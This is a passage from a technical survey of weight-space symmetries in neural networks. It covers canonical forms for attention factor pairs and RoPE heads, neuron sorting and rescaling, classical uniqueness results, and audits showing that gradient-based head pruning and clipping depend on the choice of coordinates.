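Both parts have a direct meaning. BA₁ consists of the first r columns of the product, and A′ contains the coefficients that build the remaining columns from these. For both versions of the worked pair, the result is

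```
BA₁ = [2 0]    [I | A′] = [1 0 0]
      [0 3]               [0 1 0]
      [0 0]
```

Göbel and colleagues' uniqueness proof takes one line. If two matrices on the same orbit both have this form, then for some invertible G,

[I | A′] = G[I | A″] = [G | GA″].

Comparing the first blocks gives G = I, and comparing the second gives A′ = A″. Since G = I, the other factor is also the same.

Their algorithm starts with a QR factorization of A in which R has a nonnegative diagonal, then multiplies by the inverse of R's first block. The sign convention doesn't affect the final form, because the orthogonal matrix cancels and the result is A₁⁻¹A₂.

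There is a gap in their conditions for existence. Göbel and colleagues assume that the matrix has full row rank and conclude that the first block is invertible. The matrix

```
[1 0 0]
[0 0 1]
```

has rank 2, but its second column is zero, so its first two columns do not form an invertible block. Random weights almost never have this defect. To cover every case, one can go through the columns from left to right and keep each one that is independent of those already kept. Placing the identity block in the kept columns gives the reduced row echelon form of elementary linear algebra, which exists and is unique for every A of rank r.

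| Form | Condition | What remains | Dimensions left for r = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal total norms | ‖B‖ = ‖A‖ | everything except one scale | 4,095 |
| Orthonormal columns | BᵀB = I | rotations and reflections | 2,016 |
| Balanced | BᵀB = AAᵀ | rotations and reflections | 2,016 |
| Balanced SVD | BᵀB = AAᵀ = Σ, in descending order | one sign per direction, if the singular values differ | 0 |
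| Identity block | first r columns of A equal I | nothing, if those columns are independent | 0 |

The last form is poorly suited to an attention head because the columns of W_K and W_V correspond to coordinates of the residual stream, and there is no reason to prefer the first 64 over any others. An orthogonal change of the residual basis changes A′ substantially, while the singular values stay the same and the singular directions transform with the basis.

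### RoPE heads

All of these forms can be used for the value-output pair of a RoPE head. For the query-key pair, only the equal-total-norms form can be used unchanged, because the others require a G that generally does not commute with the rotations.

The worked pair shows that switching to the balanced SVD factors can greatly change a rotary head's scores. Suppose the pair's factors are the W_Qᵀ and W_K of a head with a single rotary plane. The original and balanced factors give the same scores at distance zero, but different scores for two tokens far enough apart for a quarter turn. At that distance, the matrix that gives the scores has only two nonzero entries, one in each row. They are −6 and 1 with the original factors, and 2.45 and −2.45 with the balanced ones.

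*SVD-Attention* (2026) computes the SVD of W_QᵀW_K for RoPE models but describes it as a diagnostic proxy, because no single matrix gives the attention scores at every distance between tokens. The SVD is reasonable for a rough look at which directions a head reads, but it does not supply a standard pair of weights for the head.

If every plane has its own speed, the remaining freedom is one scale and one angle per plane, and a canonical form must fix both. Let q₁, q₂ and k₁, k₂ be a given plane's rows in W_Q and W_K.

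The standard scale makes the query block and the key block equally large, so that ‖q₁‖² + ‖q₂‖² = ‖k₁‖² + ‖k₂‖². This scale also gives the smallest sum of squares that the allowed changes can reach. For the worked pair, the sum is 14.1 rather than the 10 of a fully balanced pair, because a RoPE head generally has too little freedom to become fully balanced.

For the angle, turn the plane until the two query rows are perpendicular and the longer one comes first. The required angle φ satisfies

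tan 2φ = 2q₁ᵀq₂ / (‖q₁‖² − ‖q₂‖²),

and the new first row is cos φ q₁ + sin φ q₂. The keys turn by the same angle. A half turn also meets the condition, and it reverses all four rows, so the sign rule for the largest entry has to settle which of the two positions to use. The planes need no sorting because their speeds tell them apart. Since Tran and colleagues proved that a generic RoPE layer has no other query-key freedom apart from the order of the heads, nothing else is left to fix.

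The angle is undefined if the query rows are already perpendicular and equally long. One could instead choose a column of W_Q and rotate the plane until the column's entry is positive in the first row and zero in the second. This leaves no half-turn ambiguity, but it fails when both entries are close to zero.

Planes that rotate at the same speed can mix, so they need a joint rule. One option is to write each plane's two rows as one complex row and compute a complex SVD for all planes with that speed. This leaves each component with a free angle, instead of the free sign left by a real SVD. The ordinary canonical forms can be used for coordinates that the model does not rotate.

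### Heads that share a key

*Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) notes that query heads sharing a key must also share their rescaling, so one cannot balance each head separately.

Stacking solves the problem. Place the transposed query matrices of the group on top of one another to form a tall B, and let A be the shared W_K. Their product contains the QK products of all heads in the group, one below the other. Without RoPE, this is an ordinary factor pair with inner dimension r, so every form in the table applies to it. The balance condition becomes

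W_Q1W_Q1ᵀ + W_Q2W_Q2ᵀ + … = W_KW_Kᵀ,

where the numbers count the query heads in the group. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) uses a similar sum over the heads of a group when it extends an optimizer to shared keys. The same construction works for a shared W_V with the output matrices stacked above one another.

The heads in a group now share the inner directions of the standard pair. Each head's QK product still has its own singular directions, which are invariant under a change of basis inside the head, but the stored coordinates generally cannot align with every head's singular directions at once.

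If the model also uses RoPE, each group has one scale and one angle per plane. The sizes and the perpendicularity condition then apply to the stacked query rows. Llama-2-70B has 8 key groups per layer and heads of dimension 128, so it has 512 scales and 512 angles per layer.

### Nearly equal singular values

A canonical form gives equivalent pairs the same numbers, but it does not guarantee similar numbers for pairs whose products are almost equal. The second property matters more in practice because two trained networks rarely have exactly equal products.

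Consider

```
[2.01 0   ]        [2.01 0.01]
[0    1.99]  and   [0.01 1.99]
```

The singular directions of the first matrix are the two coordinate axes. The second matrix's singular directions are rotated by 22.5 degrees, so its leading direction is (0.92, 0.38). The matrices differ by only about 0.5% of their size, and their singular values are 2.01 and 1.99 for the first and about 2.014 and 1.986 for the second. But one entry of B in the balanced SVD pair changes from 0 to 0.54.

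If a symmetric matrix of this kind has off-diagonal entry e and diagonal entries that differ by g, the directions turn by an angle θ that satisfies tan 2θ = 2e/g. Here e = 0.01 and g = 0.02, so θ is 22.5 degrees. With a gap of 1, the same disturbance would turn the directions by only 0.6 degrees. A disturbance can turn the directions by any amount if the gap is small enough, but it never moves the singular values by more than its own size.

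When two singular values are exactly equal, the directions of their singular vectors are arbitrary within the plane they span. If R is a rotation of the two directions, then σUVᵀ = σ(UR)(VR)ᵀ, so UR and VR are as valid as U and V. Choosing the balanced SVD pair then leaves a rotation undetermined, as well as the signs.

When several singular values are close, one can report the subspace their singular vectors span instead of the individual directions. If the two directions in the example belonged to a larger matrix whose next singular value was 0.5, a similar off-diagonal entry of 0.01 between one of them and the third direction would tilt their common plane by only about 0.4 degrees, because the tilt depends on the gap between the group's singular values and those outside it. One can compare two such subspaces through their principal angles, as with the subspaces of attention heads. The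 part of the product that maps the right subspace to the left one is equally stable, so one can also report what the group does as a whole.

This works well only if there are clear gaps between the singular values. If the 64 singular values of a head fell from 10 to 0.6 by a constant ratio, each would be about 4.5% larger than the next. No cutoff would stand out, and the gaps near the bottom would be less than 0.03. It would then be sensible to report the leading subspaces for several dimensions, with the gap after each, and to compare the gaps with the differences expected from rounding or from another training run.

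It is also possible to stop at the balanced form and use only what its remaining rotation leaves alone. For balanced factors,

(BA)(BA)ᵀ = B(AAᵀ)Bᵀ = B(BᵀB)Bᵀ = (BBᵀ)².

BBᵀ is therefore the square root of a matrix that depends only on the product. It weights the output directions by their singular values, and computing it doesn't require telling those directions apart. For each of the two matrices above, BBᵀ equals the matrix itself, so it changes by only 0.01, while the factor entry changed by 0.54.

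### A nearly singular identity block

The identity-block form does not depend on gaps between singular values, but it has a matching weakness. Take B = I and

```
A = [1 0    0]    which becomes    [1 0 0  ]
    [0 0.01 1]                     [0 1 100]
```

If the entry 0.01 changes to −0.01, the 100 becomes −100, so a change of 0.02 in the product moves a canonical entry by 200. The form exists and is unique in both cases because the first two columns of A are independent, but the block is close to singular, so inverting it magnifies small differences. It also magnifies rounding errors, which is a practical concern for low-precision weights.

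Göbel and colleagues used networks to simulate a family of physical systems with two adjustable constants. They found that the weights varied less smoothly with these constants after conversion to canonical form. The identity block may not be the only cause, because the procedure also sorts some frequencies and fixes their signs.

Choosing a set of r columns whose determinant is largest in absolute value prevents the large entries. By Cramer's rule, each entry of A′ is the ratio of another such determinant to this one, so no entry exceeds 1 in absolute value. In the example, this selects the first and third columns and gives the second column the coefficient 0.01 or −0.01. The choice does not depend on the factorization, because replacing A with G⁻¹A multiplies all these determinants by the same number. Searching every set is impractical for a large matrix, but picking columns greedily usually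 gives a good block.

Two networks may then have their identity blocks in different columns, so their entries no longer correspond. Comparing a collection of networks would require a single set of columns that is well conditioned for all of them, and such a set may not exist.

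## Sorting neurons and normalizing their scales

A neuron layer computes W_out σ(W_in x + b), and the nonlinear activation function σ between its two matrices keeps them from being a factor pair. Multiplying W_in and b by an invertible matrix G preserves the layer only if another matrix can undo G on the other side of σ. There must be a matrix H with

σ(Gz) = Hσ(z) for every vector z,

and W_out then becomes W_out H⁻¹.

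### What survives a nonlinearity

Most matrices G have no such H. ReLU, for example, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. If the first row of G added two coordinates, there would have to be numbers p and q with

ReLU(z₁ + z₂) = p ReLU(z₁) + q ReLU(z₂).

The inputs (1, −1) and (−1, 1) force p and q to be zero, but at (1, 1) the left side is 2.

*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) proves the general result, which *Scale Equivariant Graph Metanetworks* (2024) restates with its conditions. Suppose σ is neither constant nor linear, is differentiable except at finitely many points, and produces an invertible matrix when applied to each entry of the identity matrix. Then G must be a permutation matrix times a diagonal matrix, so it can reorder neurons and multiply each one by a number, but it cannot mix them. *Relative Representations*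 (2024) lists ReLU, GELU and the sigmoid as examples of such functions.

Which multipliers are possible depends on the function:

| Layer with n neurons | Change to a single neuron | Continuous dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| No nonlinearity | any invertible mixing with the others | n² |
| tanh | sign flip | 0 |
| ReLU | positive scaling | n |
| GELU | none | 0 |
| SwiGLU | nonzero scaling between up and down matrices | n |

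Flipping the signs of a tanh neuron's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights doesn't change the network's output, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). For ReLU, ReLU(cz) = c ReLU(z) when c is positive, so multiplying the incoming weights and bias by c and dividing the outgoing weights by c also leaves the output unchanged. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (Dong and Cheng, 2026) treats the wider class of activations with σ(cz) = cᵖσ(z), where the outgoing weights must be divided by cᵖ. GELU is a smooth relative of ReLU whose bend has a fixed width, so rescaling its input changes the shape of the curve, and the neurons can only be reordered.

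Many recent language models use SwiGLU layers, which have three matrices:

W_down(SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x).

SiLU is another smooth relative of ReLU, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. For a given x, the gate acts as a diagonal matrix between W_up and W_down, much as a rotation acts between the queries and keys of a RoPE head. Only diagonal matrices commute with every diagonal matrix, so the remaining freedom is one scale per neuron. Kim's rule is to multiply a neuron's row of W_up by c, divide its column of W_down by c, and leave the gate unchanged. The scale c can be negative because W_up x does not pass through a nonlinearity. Llama-2 7B has 32 layers of 11,008 such neurons, so this freedom has 352,256 dimensions.

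### The classical results

Hecht-Nielsen described the reordering of neurons in 1990. As Zhao and colleagues recount, he constructed a cone in weight space that contains a reordered copy of every network. For one hidden layer of n neurons, the cone takes up 1/n of the space. He also proved that a minimal search set exists, in which no two points are reorderings of each other. *On the Geometry of Feedforward Neural Network Error Surfaces* (1993), by Chen, Lu and Hecht-Nielsen, derives simple conditions that define such sets for tanh networks.

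The signs of n tanh neurons in a layer can be chosen in 2ⁿ ways and the neurons can be ordered in n! ways, so a typical network with one hidden layer has 2ⁿ·n! equivalent versions. For three neurons, that is 8 × 6 = 48. With several hidden layers, the counts for each layer multiply. GELU neurons have no sign flips, but the 3,072 in one layer of GPT-2 Small can be ordered in about 10⁹³⁸¹ ways.

Sussmann proved in 1992 that a tanh network with one hidden layer has no other equivalents, provided it is irreducible. Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, sets out the condition for a network with a single input,

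f(x) = d + a₁ tanh(b₁x + c₁) + … + aₙ tanh(bₙx + cₙ).

It is reducible if

- some outgoing weight aᵢ is zero,
- some incoming weight bᵢ is zero, or
- two neurons have the same pair (b, c), or pairs that differ only in sign.

Sussmann also showed that a network is reducible exactly when fewer neurons could compute the same function.

A short argument for the single-input case extends f to complex numbers. The function tanh(bx + c) becomes infinite at points called poles, which lie on the vertical line through −c/b, the nearest at a distance of π/(2|b|) from the real axis. For any pole of f nearest to the real axis, the distance from the axis gives |b| for the neuron that produces it, the horizontal position gives c/b, and the residue is a/b. These determine a, b and c up to a common sign. Irreducibility ensures that a is not zero and that no other neuron contributes at that pole. Subtracting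 the neuron and repeating the procedure recovers the whole network, apart from order and signs.

Fefferman and Markel extended uniqueness to deeper tanh networks in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net from Its Output* (1993). They assume, among other things, that the biases in a layer are nonzero and differ in absolute value. This assumption also means that sorting a layer's neurons by the absolute value of their biases produces no ties.

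### The algorithm

For a layer without dead or duplicate neurons, a canonical form takes three steps:

1. Fix each neuron's scale or sign. For ReLU, divide the incoming weights and bias by the length of the incoming weight vector, and multiply the outgoing weights by that length. For tanh, if the first nonzero incoming weight is negative, flip the signs of the incoming weights, the bias and the outgoing weights.
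2. Sort the neurons by their first incoming weight, largest first. Break ties with the second incoming weight and so on, then with the bias.
3. Put the columns of W_out in the same order.

A GELU layer needs only sorting. In a SwiGLU layer, one can scale each row of W_up to have length one and a positive first nonzero entry, multiply the corresponding column of W_down by the inverse of the scaling factor, and sort the neurons by their rows of W_gate.

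Here is a ReLU layer with two inputs and one output, before and after the first step:

| Neuron | Incoming | Bias | Outgoing | New incoming | New bias | New outgoing | Final position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 4) | 5 | 2 | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 10 | second |
| 2 | (0, −2) | 1 | 3 | (0, −1) | 0.5 | 6 | third |
| 3 | (0.4, −0.3) | 0.1 | 4 | (0.8, −0.6) | 0.2 | 2 | first |

For the input (1, 0), the neurons contribute 16, 3 and 2 to the output before and after, totaling 21. The scaling has to come before the sorting because equivalent copies of the layer could otherwise be sorted differently. Sorting by the stored weights would put neuron 1 first, but an equivalent copy could have incoming weights for neuron 3 that are ten times as large, which would put neuron 3 first.

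With tanh instead of ReLU, the first step only flips the signs of neuron 2's weights and bias, giving it incoming weights (0, 2), bias −1 and outgoing weight −3. Sorting then puts the neurons in the order 1, 3, 2, and all 48 equivalent versions of the network reduce to this one.

Other sort keys work. Farrugia-Roberts describes an older algorithm by Rüger and Ossen that makes every bias positive and sorts by bias. In a transformer, a neuron's first incoming weight multiplies one coordinate of the residual stream, so two models that differ by a rotation of the stream would generally sort their neurons differently. Biases and the lengths of weight vectors are safer keys because a rotation doesn't change them.

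In a network with several consecutive neuron layers, the algorithm starts at the first layer and works upward, because each layer's outgoing weights are the next layer's incoming weights.

### Other ways to set the scale

Another way to normalize a neuron's scale is to balance it, making its incoming and outgoing weights equal in length. If the incoming weights have length n₁ and the outgoing weights have length n₂, multiplying the incoming weights by √(n₂/n₁) and dividing the outgoing weights by the same number gives both length √(n₁n₂). For neuron 1 above, the lengths 5 and 2 both become about 3.16. This minimizes the sum of the squared weights, as balancing a factor pair does. Balancing a deep network takes repeated passes because changing one layer disturbs its neighbours, whereas setting incoming lengths to one takes a single pass.

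*Scale redundancy and soft gauge fixing in positively homogeneous neural networks* (Terin, 2026) encourages balance during training instead of imposing it afterwards. It adds a penalty to the training loss, equal to λ times the average of (log n₁ − log n₂)² over the neurons. Unlike an exact rescaling, a gradient step on this penalty changes a neuron's contribution to the output unless the neuron is already balanced. For example, if n₁ = 2 and n₂ = 1, the outgoing weights grow four times as fast, in relative terms, as the incoming weights shrink, so the product n₁n₂ and the neuron's contribution both increase. Terin presents the penalty as acting only on the redundant scales, but the paper's own equations include this effect.

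Terin tested the penalty on a regression problem with one input, using a ReLU network with 20 hidden neurons and averaging over several random starts:

| Penalty strength λ | Training error | Validation error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.536 | 0.517 ± 0.004 |
| 0.05 | 0.531 | 0.516 ± 0.004 |
| 0.2 | 0.524 | 0.542 ± 0.041 |
| 0.5 | 0.518 | 0.63 ± 0.16 |

The small improvement at 0.05 is well within the spread between runs. Terin's main claim is that the penalty stabilizes training. At a learning rate of 0.02, training was unstable across random starts without the penalty but stable with λ = 0.2. Yet the unstable runs had an average validation error of 0.521, lower than the penalized runs had at any of the three learning rates tested (0.525 to 0.568). The experiment therefore gives little reason to expect better networks from soft gauge fixing.

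In *Deep Networks on Toroids*, Pittorino, Ferraro and colleagues (2022) normalize trained ReLU classifiers so that distances between them are more meaningful. Working layer by layer, they scale each hidden neuron's incoming weights to length one and move the original scale into the next layer's weights. They then rescale the whole last layer to a fixed length, which preserves the classifier's decisions but changes its output scores. To remove the freedom to reorder neurons, they match the neurons of one network to those of another instead of sorting each network separately.

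### Dead and duplicate neurons

Step 1 cannot normalize a neuron whose incoming weights are all zero. Such a neuron outputs a constant, which the output bias can absorb. If a neuron's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights can take any values without affecting the network's output, but the algorithm would still normalize and sort them.

Like attention heads with equal QK products, two neurons with the same incoming weights and bias can be combined by adding their outputs, so outgoing weights of 5 and 1 are equivalent to 3 and 3 or to 100 and −94. For ReLU, one neuron's incoming weights and bias need only be a positive multiple of the other's. Dong and Cheng exclude this case, along with vanishing neurons.

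Farrugia-Roberts handles all of these cases for tanh networks with one hidden layer by adding a reduction stage before fixing the signs and sorting the neurons. The algorithm looks for a neuron that meets one of the conditions for reducibility. It moves any constant output to the output bias or merges the outgoing weights of two duplicates, then sets the spare neuron's weights to zero. It repeats this until no condition holds, because one reduction can make another possible. For example, merging duplicates with outgoing weights 2 and −2 leaves a dead neuron. The remaining network is irreducible, so by Sussmann's theorem, equivalent networks end up with the same parameters.

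A spare neuron also changes the shape of the set of equivalent networks. Normally the reordered versions of a network are isolated points, or separate pieces if neurons can be rescaled. With a spare neuron, one can copy another neuron's incoming weights and bias into it, gradually shift the outgoing weights to it, and then clear the original neuron without changing the function. Three such moves swap two neurons. Farrugia-Roberts proves that paths of this kind connect all equivalents of a reducible tanh network, and that seven straight segments are enough to join any two if at least half of the neurons are spare.

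For trained networks, an implementation has to choose a tolerance below which it treats neurons as dead or duplicate, and networks near that threshold can get quite different canonical forms.

### No continuous rule for ordering neurons

Exact ties in the sort key do little harm. Comparing further weights can break them, and if two neurons agree in every weight, their order makes no difference. Near-ties are worse because a small change in the weights can reorder the neurons. Suppose two neurons have incoming weights (0.601, 0.8) and (0.600, −0.8). Lowering 0.601 to 0.599 swaps them, so the second entry of the top row jumps from 0.8 to −0.8.

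*Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization* (Dym, Lawrence and Siegel, 2024) proves that a better sorting key cannot remove the discontinuity. For two or more vectors with at least two entries each, every rule that picks one standard order is discontinuous somewhere. For example, two points in a plane can swap places by rotating half a turn about their midpoint. They never meet, so a continuous rule must call the same point "first" throughout. But the set of points is the same at the end as at the start, so the rule must now call the other point first. Sorting single numbers is continuous, and this contradiction does not arise there because points on a line cannot swap places without meeting.

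Every neuron has at least one incoming and one outgoing weight, so the theorem applies to neuron layers. The sign rule for singular vectors must jump for a similar reason. The theorem does not show where the jumps occur, and a particular collection of networks may lie far from them.

Dym and colleagues' alternative uses several orders at once. To evaluate some function of the vectors x₁, …, xₙ, choose directions a₁, …, a_m, sort the vectors along each direction, evaluate the function on every sorted version, and take a weighted average. The weight for direction aᵢ is proportional to the smallest gap between neighbours in that ordering,

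min |aᵢᵀ(x_s − x_t)| over all pairs s ≠ t.

As two vectors approach a tie along one direction, that direction's weight in the average falls to zero before the vectors change order, so the average does not jump. For n distinct vectors with d entries each, n(d − 1) directions are enough, and almost any choice of directions works. An average with equal weights would need all n! orders. One layer of GPT-2 Small has 1,537 numbers per neuron and would still need about 4.7 million directions, so in practice one would have to sample them.

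The result is a continuous function that does not depend on the order of the neurons, but it is not a canonical form. Averaging the sorted weights themselves would blend different neurons and change what the network computes. The method is therefore suitable for feeding weights into another model, but not for reading them directly.

Dym and colleagues tested the method on points in a plane rather than on network weights, turning handwritten digits into sets of 100 points in random order. A small network classified 25.5% correctly without sorting and 85.6% after sorting along one axis. Weighted averaging reached 88.4% with 25 sampled orders per digit, but 75.5% with one. Using 25 orders improved accuracy by about 3 percentage points over plain sorting and required 25 times as many evaluations.

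### ReLU symmetries that sorting misses

For a ReLU network with one hidden layer and generic weights, reordering and positive scaling are the only freedoms. Zhao and colleagues describe the exception as two neurons that switch on and off at the same boundary, but there are others. Since ReLU(−z) = ReLU(z) − z, reversing several neurons changes nothing if the linear terms add up to zero. For example,

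ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) + ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) = ReLU(−x₁) + ReLU(−x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂),

although no two neurons on the same side share a boundary. GELU satisfies the same identity, so GELU layers have this exception too. It requires an exact relation between the weights, which random weights almost never satisfy.

In deeper ReLU networks, extra freedom is common. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, describe four ways in which it arises:

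- A neuron never switches on, for instance because all its inputs are nonnegative while its weights and bias are negative.
- Two neurons in consecutive layers are never active together, so the weight between them has no effect.
- A later neuron outputs zero over a whole region and erases distinctions that earlier layers made there.
- The inputs that activate a neuron all lie in a lower-dimensional flat space, so its weights can tilt around that space.

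The second mechanism alone can make the algorithm give different results for networks that compute the same function. Let p = ReLU(x) and q = ReLU(−x), and let a neuron in the next layer compute ReLU(q − tp − 1) for some t ≥ 0. This neuron is active only when x < −1, where p is zero, so t does not affect its output. But normalization gives it incoming weights (0, 1) and bias −1 when t = 0, and incoming weights (−0.6, 0.8) and bias −0.8 when t = 0.75.

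To estimate how often such freedom occurs, Grigsby and colleagues counted the independent ways in which small weight changes alter the output of randomly initialized networks. They took the maximum possible count as a sign that a network has no hidden symmetries. Among networks with three hidden layers, 25%, 48% and 66% reached this maximum at widths of 5, 10 and 15. With five hidden layers, the shares fell to 1%, 3% and 5%. These shares are lower bounds because the method tests finitely many inputs. The networks were also tiny and untrained. Grigsby and colleagues also proved that if no layer is narrower than the input, a set of weights with positive volume has no hidden symmetries.

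Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, show how reversing a neuron becomes easier inside a deep network. A layer that follows a ReLU layer receives only nonnegative inputs, so a neuron with nonnegative weights and bias is always active and acts as a linear function. It can absorb the linear term from a reversed neuron. For x₁, x₂ ≥ 0,

ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂) = ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + ReLU(2x₁ + x₂).

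The incoming weights are (1, −1) and (1, 2) on the left, and (−1, 1) and (2, 1) on the right, so no reordering or scaling of the neurons turns one set into the other.

Gegenfurtner and colleagues study a class of networks with two hidden layers that they call bottleneck architectures. For generic weights, they list every symmetry of these networks and give a polynomial-time algorithm for deciding whether two of them are equivalent. They also construct networks in which each pair of consecutive layers has only the standard symmetries but the whole network has additional ones. Checking a ReLU network one pair of layers at a time can therefore miss equivalences.

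Transformers with GELU avoid the mechanisms that need an output of exactly zero, but only in exact arithmetic. Because normalization bounds the inputs to a neuron layer, a sufficiently negative bias keeps a neuron's pre-activation far below zero on every input. GELU(−10) is already smaller than 10⁻²² in absolute value, so such a neuron is effectively dead, even though its weights are fully determined algebraically.

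## Experiments that rewrite a network without changing its function

The proofs in the preceding sections show which changes to the weights leave a network's output unchanged. Researchers can use these changes, called gauge transformations, to test whether a measurement of weights, gradients or internal vectors depends on the choice of coordinates. They apply a gauge transformation to a trained model, confirm that the outputs still match, and repeat the measurement. If the result changes, the difference comes from the coordinates, because both versions compute the same function. An unchanged result is weaker evidence, since it shows only that the measurement doesn't depend on the transformations tested.

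### Ranking heads by their gradients

To shrink a model, developers often delete the attention heads whose weights have the smallest loss gradients. Multiplying a head's query matrix by c and its key matrix by 1/c changes these gradients but not the head's output. Kim measured how much such rescalings affect decisions about trained models.

Each audit covers one layer and one kind of factor pair, either query-key or value-output. Kim gives every head in the layer its own scale between 0.125 and 10 and continues only if the outputs of the original and rescaled versions match. Kim then ranks the heads by gradient norm in each version and counts how many appear in both top threes.

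The audits also cover clipping, which some privacy-preserving training methods use to limit the influence of any single example. Clipping shrinks an example's gradient if its norm exceeds a threshold. Kim sets the threshold at the median norm in the original version and counts the examples that switch between clipped and unclipped after the rewrite.

| Models | Task | Audits | Median top-3 overlap | Median share of clipping decisions flipped |
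|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, BERT, RoBERTa, ELECTRA | text classification | 66 | 1/3 | 20.8% |
| ViT-base | image classification | 24 | 1/3 | 50% |
| GPT-2 Medium | next-token prediction | 48 | 1/3 | 50% |
| GPT-2 Large | next-token prediction | 72 | 1/3 | 50% |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | next-token prediction | 44 | 1/2 | 50% |

For the text classifiers, Kim computed gradients on 128 examples and clipping decisions on 48. In the median audit, the two versions agreed on one of the three most important heads. Two random choices of three heads out of twelve would share 0.75 heads on average, so this agreement is little better than chance.

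Clipping fails for a different reason, which is that the gradient norms grow while the threshold stays fixed. In a separate test on DistilBERT, the median norm grew by a factor of 3.5, so many more examples exceeded the threshold, although the order of the examples by norm hardly changed (the average rank correlation was 0.998). If every example ends up above the original median, the clipping decision flips for the half that started below it, as in the last four rows.

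As a control, Kim also compared the ViT's input-pixel gradients, which depend only on the function the network computes. Their cosine similarity was at least 0.99998 for every image.

To measure how the disagreement affects accuracy, Kim deleted the 15% of heads with the smallest gradients across a whole text classifier, in 14 tests. The largest gap between the two versions occurred for ELECTRA on SST-2, a task of judging whether film reviews are positive. Kim deleted 22 of the 144 heads in each version, 18 of which were the same. Deleting the heads selected in the original coordinates reduced accuracy from 95.18% to 50.92%, which is about chance, while deleting those selected in the rewritten coordinates reduced it only to 94.84%. The first selection included every head in the final layer, and the second included all but two of them. Before the deletion, the two versions had made identical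 predictions on the 128 test examples. The worse selection came from the coordinates that training produced, so this case gives no reason to trust them over others.

A different selection sometimes matters less. In six LoRA adapters, Kim ranked the inner coordinates by gradient and deleted the lowest quarter. The selections were again quite different between the two versions, but the median accuracy gap was 0.34 percentage points for one base model and zero for the other.

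### Any ranking is possible

Kim also proves that rescaling can produce every possible ranking of the heads. Let a and b be the squared norms of the loss gradients for the factors A and B. Replacing B with cB and A with A/c multiplies the first gradient by c and divides the second by c, so the combined score S satisfies

S² = ac² + b/c².

The smallest value of S² is 2√(ab), and S² grows without limit as c becomes very large or very small. A head can therefore have any score at or above its minimum. The scales of different heads are independent, so we can produce any ranking by giving the heads increasing scores in the desired order, starting above the largest minimum.

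For example, suppose one head has a = b = 1 and another has a = b = 4, so their squared scores are 2 and 8. Setting c to about 3.15 for the first head raises its squared score to 10, which ranks it above the second.

The theorem requires both gradients of every head to be nonzero. Where heads share a key matrix, it applies to whole groups rather than individual query heads. Kim applied the construction to one layer of DistilBERT, using scales between 0.159 and 4.53, and exactly reversed the ranking of its 12 heads without changing any prediction.

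A related result concerns clipping under a general change of basis G. If the factor gradients D_A and D_B both have rank r, the smallest combined gradient norm on the orbit is

√(2‖D_B D_A‖_*),

where ‖·‖_* is the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values. With a threshold below this number, every version of the factor pair exceeds it. With any higher threshold, some versions exceed it and others do not, so the function alone cannot determine the decision.

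### Milder rescalings

Kim chose scales as extreme as 0.125 and 10 as a stress test and repeated the experiments with narrower ranges:

| Range of scales | Mean top-3 overlap, DistilBERT | Mean share of clipping decisions flipped, DistilBERT | Accuracy gap after pruning, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 2 | 0.787 | 3.4% | 17.9 points |
| 0.25 to 4 | 0.605 | 10.0% | 18.4 points |
| 0.125 to 10 | 0.512 | 19.0% | 19.9 points |

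The first two columns of results are averages over 324 and 216 runs. The last column comes from a single model on MRPC, a paraphrase recognition task, after deleting the 15% of heads with the smallest gradients. The gap in this column barely grows with the range because the damage depends on which heads change places in the ranking. The same test with mild scales gave gaps below half a point on two other tasks, but deleting the highest-ranked heads instead gave a gap of 18.5 points on one of them.

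Kim argues that coordinate differences as large as those in ordinary checkpoints are enough to change such decisions, but the experiments don't establish this. Balancing the heads in the public checkpoints that Kim examined requires scales between 0.837 and 1.077, a much narrower range than 0.5 to 2. The mild tests are more relevant to models that software has deliberately rescaled, for example to store them at lower precision. Kim points out that developers often run a gradient-based pruning step after such a rescaling.

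### Three remedies

Three alternatives to the raw gradient norm gave the same top three heads in both versions in all 66 text-classifier audits:

- Delete each head in turn and measure how much the model's output scores change.
- Multiply the norm of each gradient by the norm of the weights it belongs to, so that c cancels.
- Rescale the two factors to equal norms before computing the gradients.

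For the second and third, the agreement follows from algebra, so the audits mainly confirm that the code is correct. Both fail under a G that mixes the inner coordinates, because they remove only one scale per factor pair. Deleting whole heads works for every gauge transformation inside a head, but it takes a separate evaluation for each head. Kim's invariant score for the product also works for any G.

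Agreement between the two versions does not guarantee a good pruned model. In one experiment, Kim pruned 28 of RoBERTa's 144 heads on MRPC over four rounds, recomputing the gradients each round. Without balancing, the final accuracy was 89.22% in the original coordinates and 89.95% in the rewritten ones. With balancing, both versions lost the same heads and ended at 88.24%, lower by only four and seven of the 408 test examples, respectively.

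### Sharpness

Sharpness measures how much the loss rises when the weights change slightly. Many researchers have suspected that networks in flat regions of the loss generalize better, losing less performance between training data and new data. Ordinary sharpness depends on the gauge. In the first section's example with loss ½(xy − 1)², the greatest curvature at a point on the curve xy = 1 is x² + y², which is 2 at (1, 1) and about 100 at (10, 0.1), although both points represent the same function.

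Adaptive sharpness limits each weight's change in proportion to its size, which solves this problem for single numbers but not for matrices. A weight of zero cannot change under this rule, so the result depends on where the zeros are. In the first section's worked pair, changes to the nonzero entries of B and A can alter only the diagonal of the product. In the transformed pair, BG has a 2 in its upper right corner, and changing that 2 also alters an off-diagonal entry of the product. If the loss is sensitive to that off-diagonal entry, the two pairs have different adaptive sharpness.

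In a study mostly of transformers, *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) found that adaptive sharpness does not correlate well with generalization. Da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025), in *Hide & Seek*, attribute this to the large gauge freedom of attention and propose a corrected measure, geodesic sharpness. For each factor pair, it works as follows:

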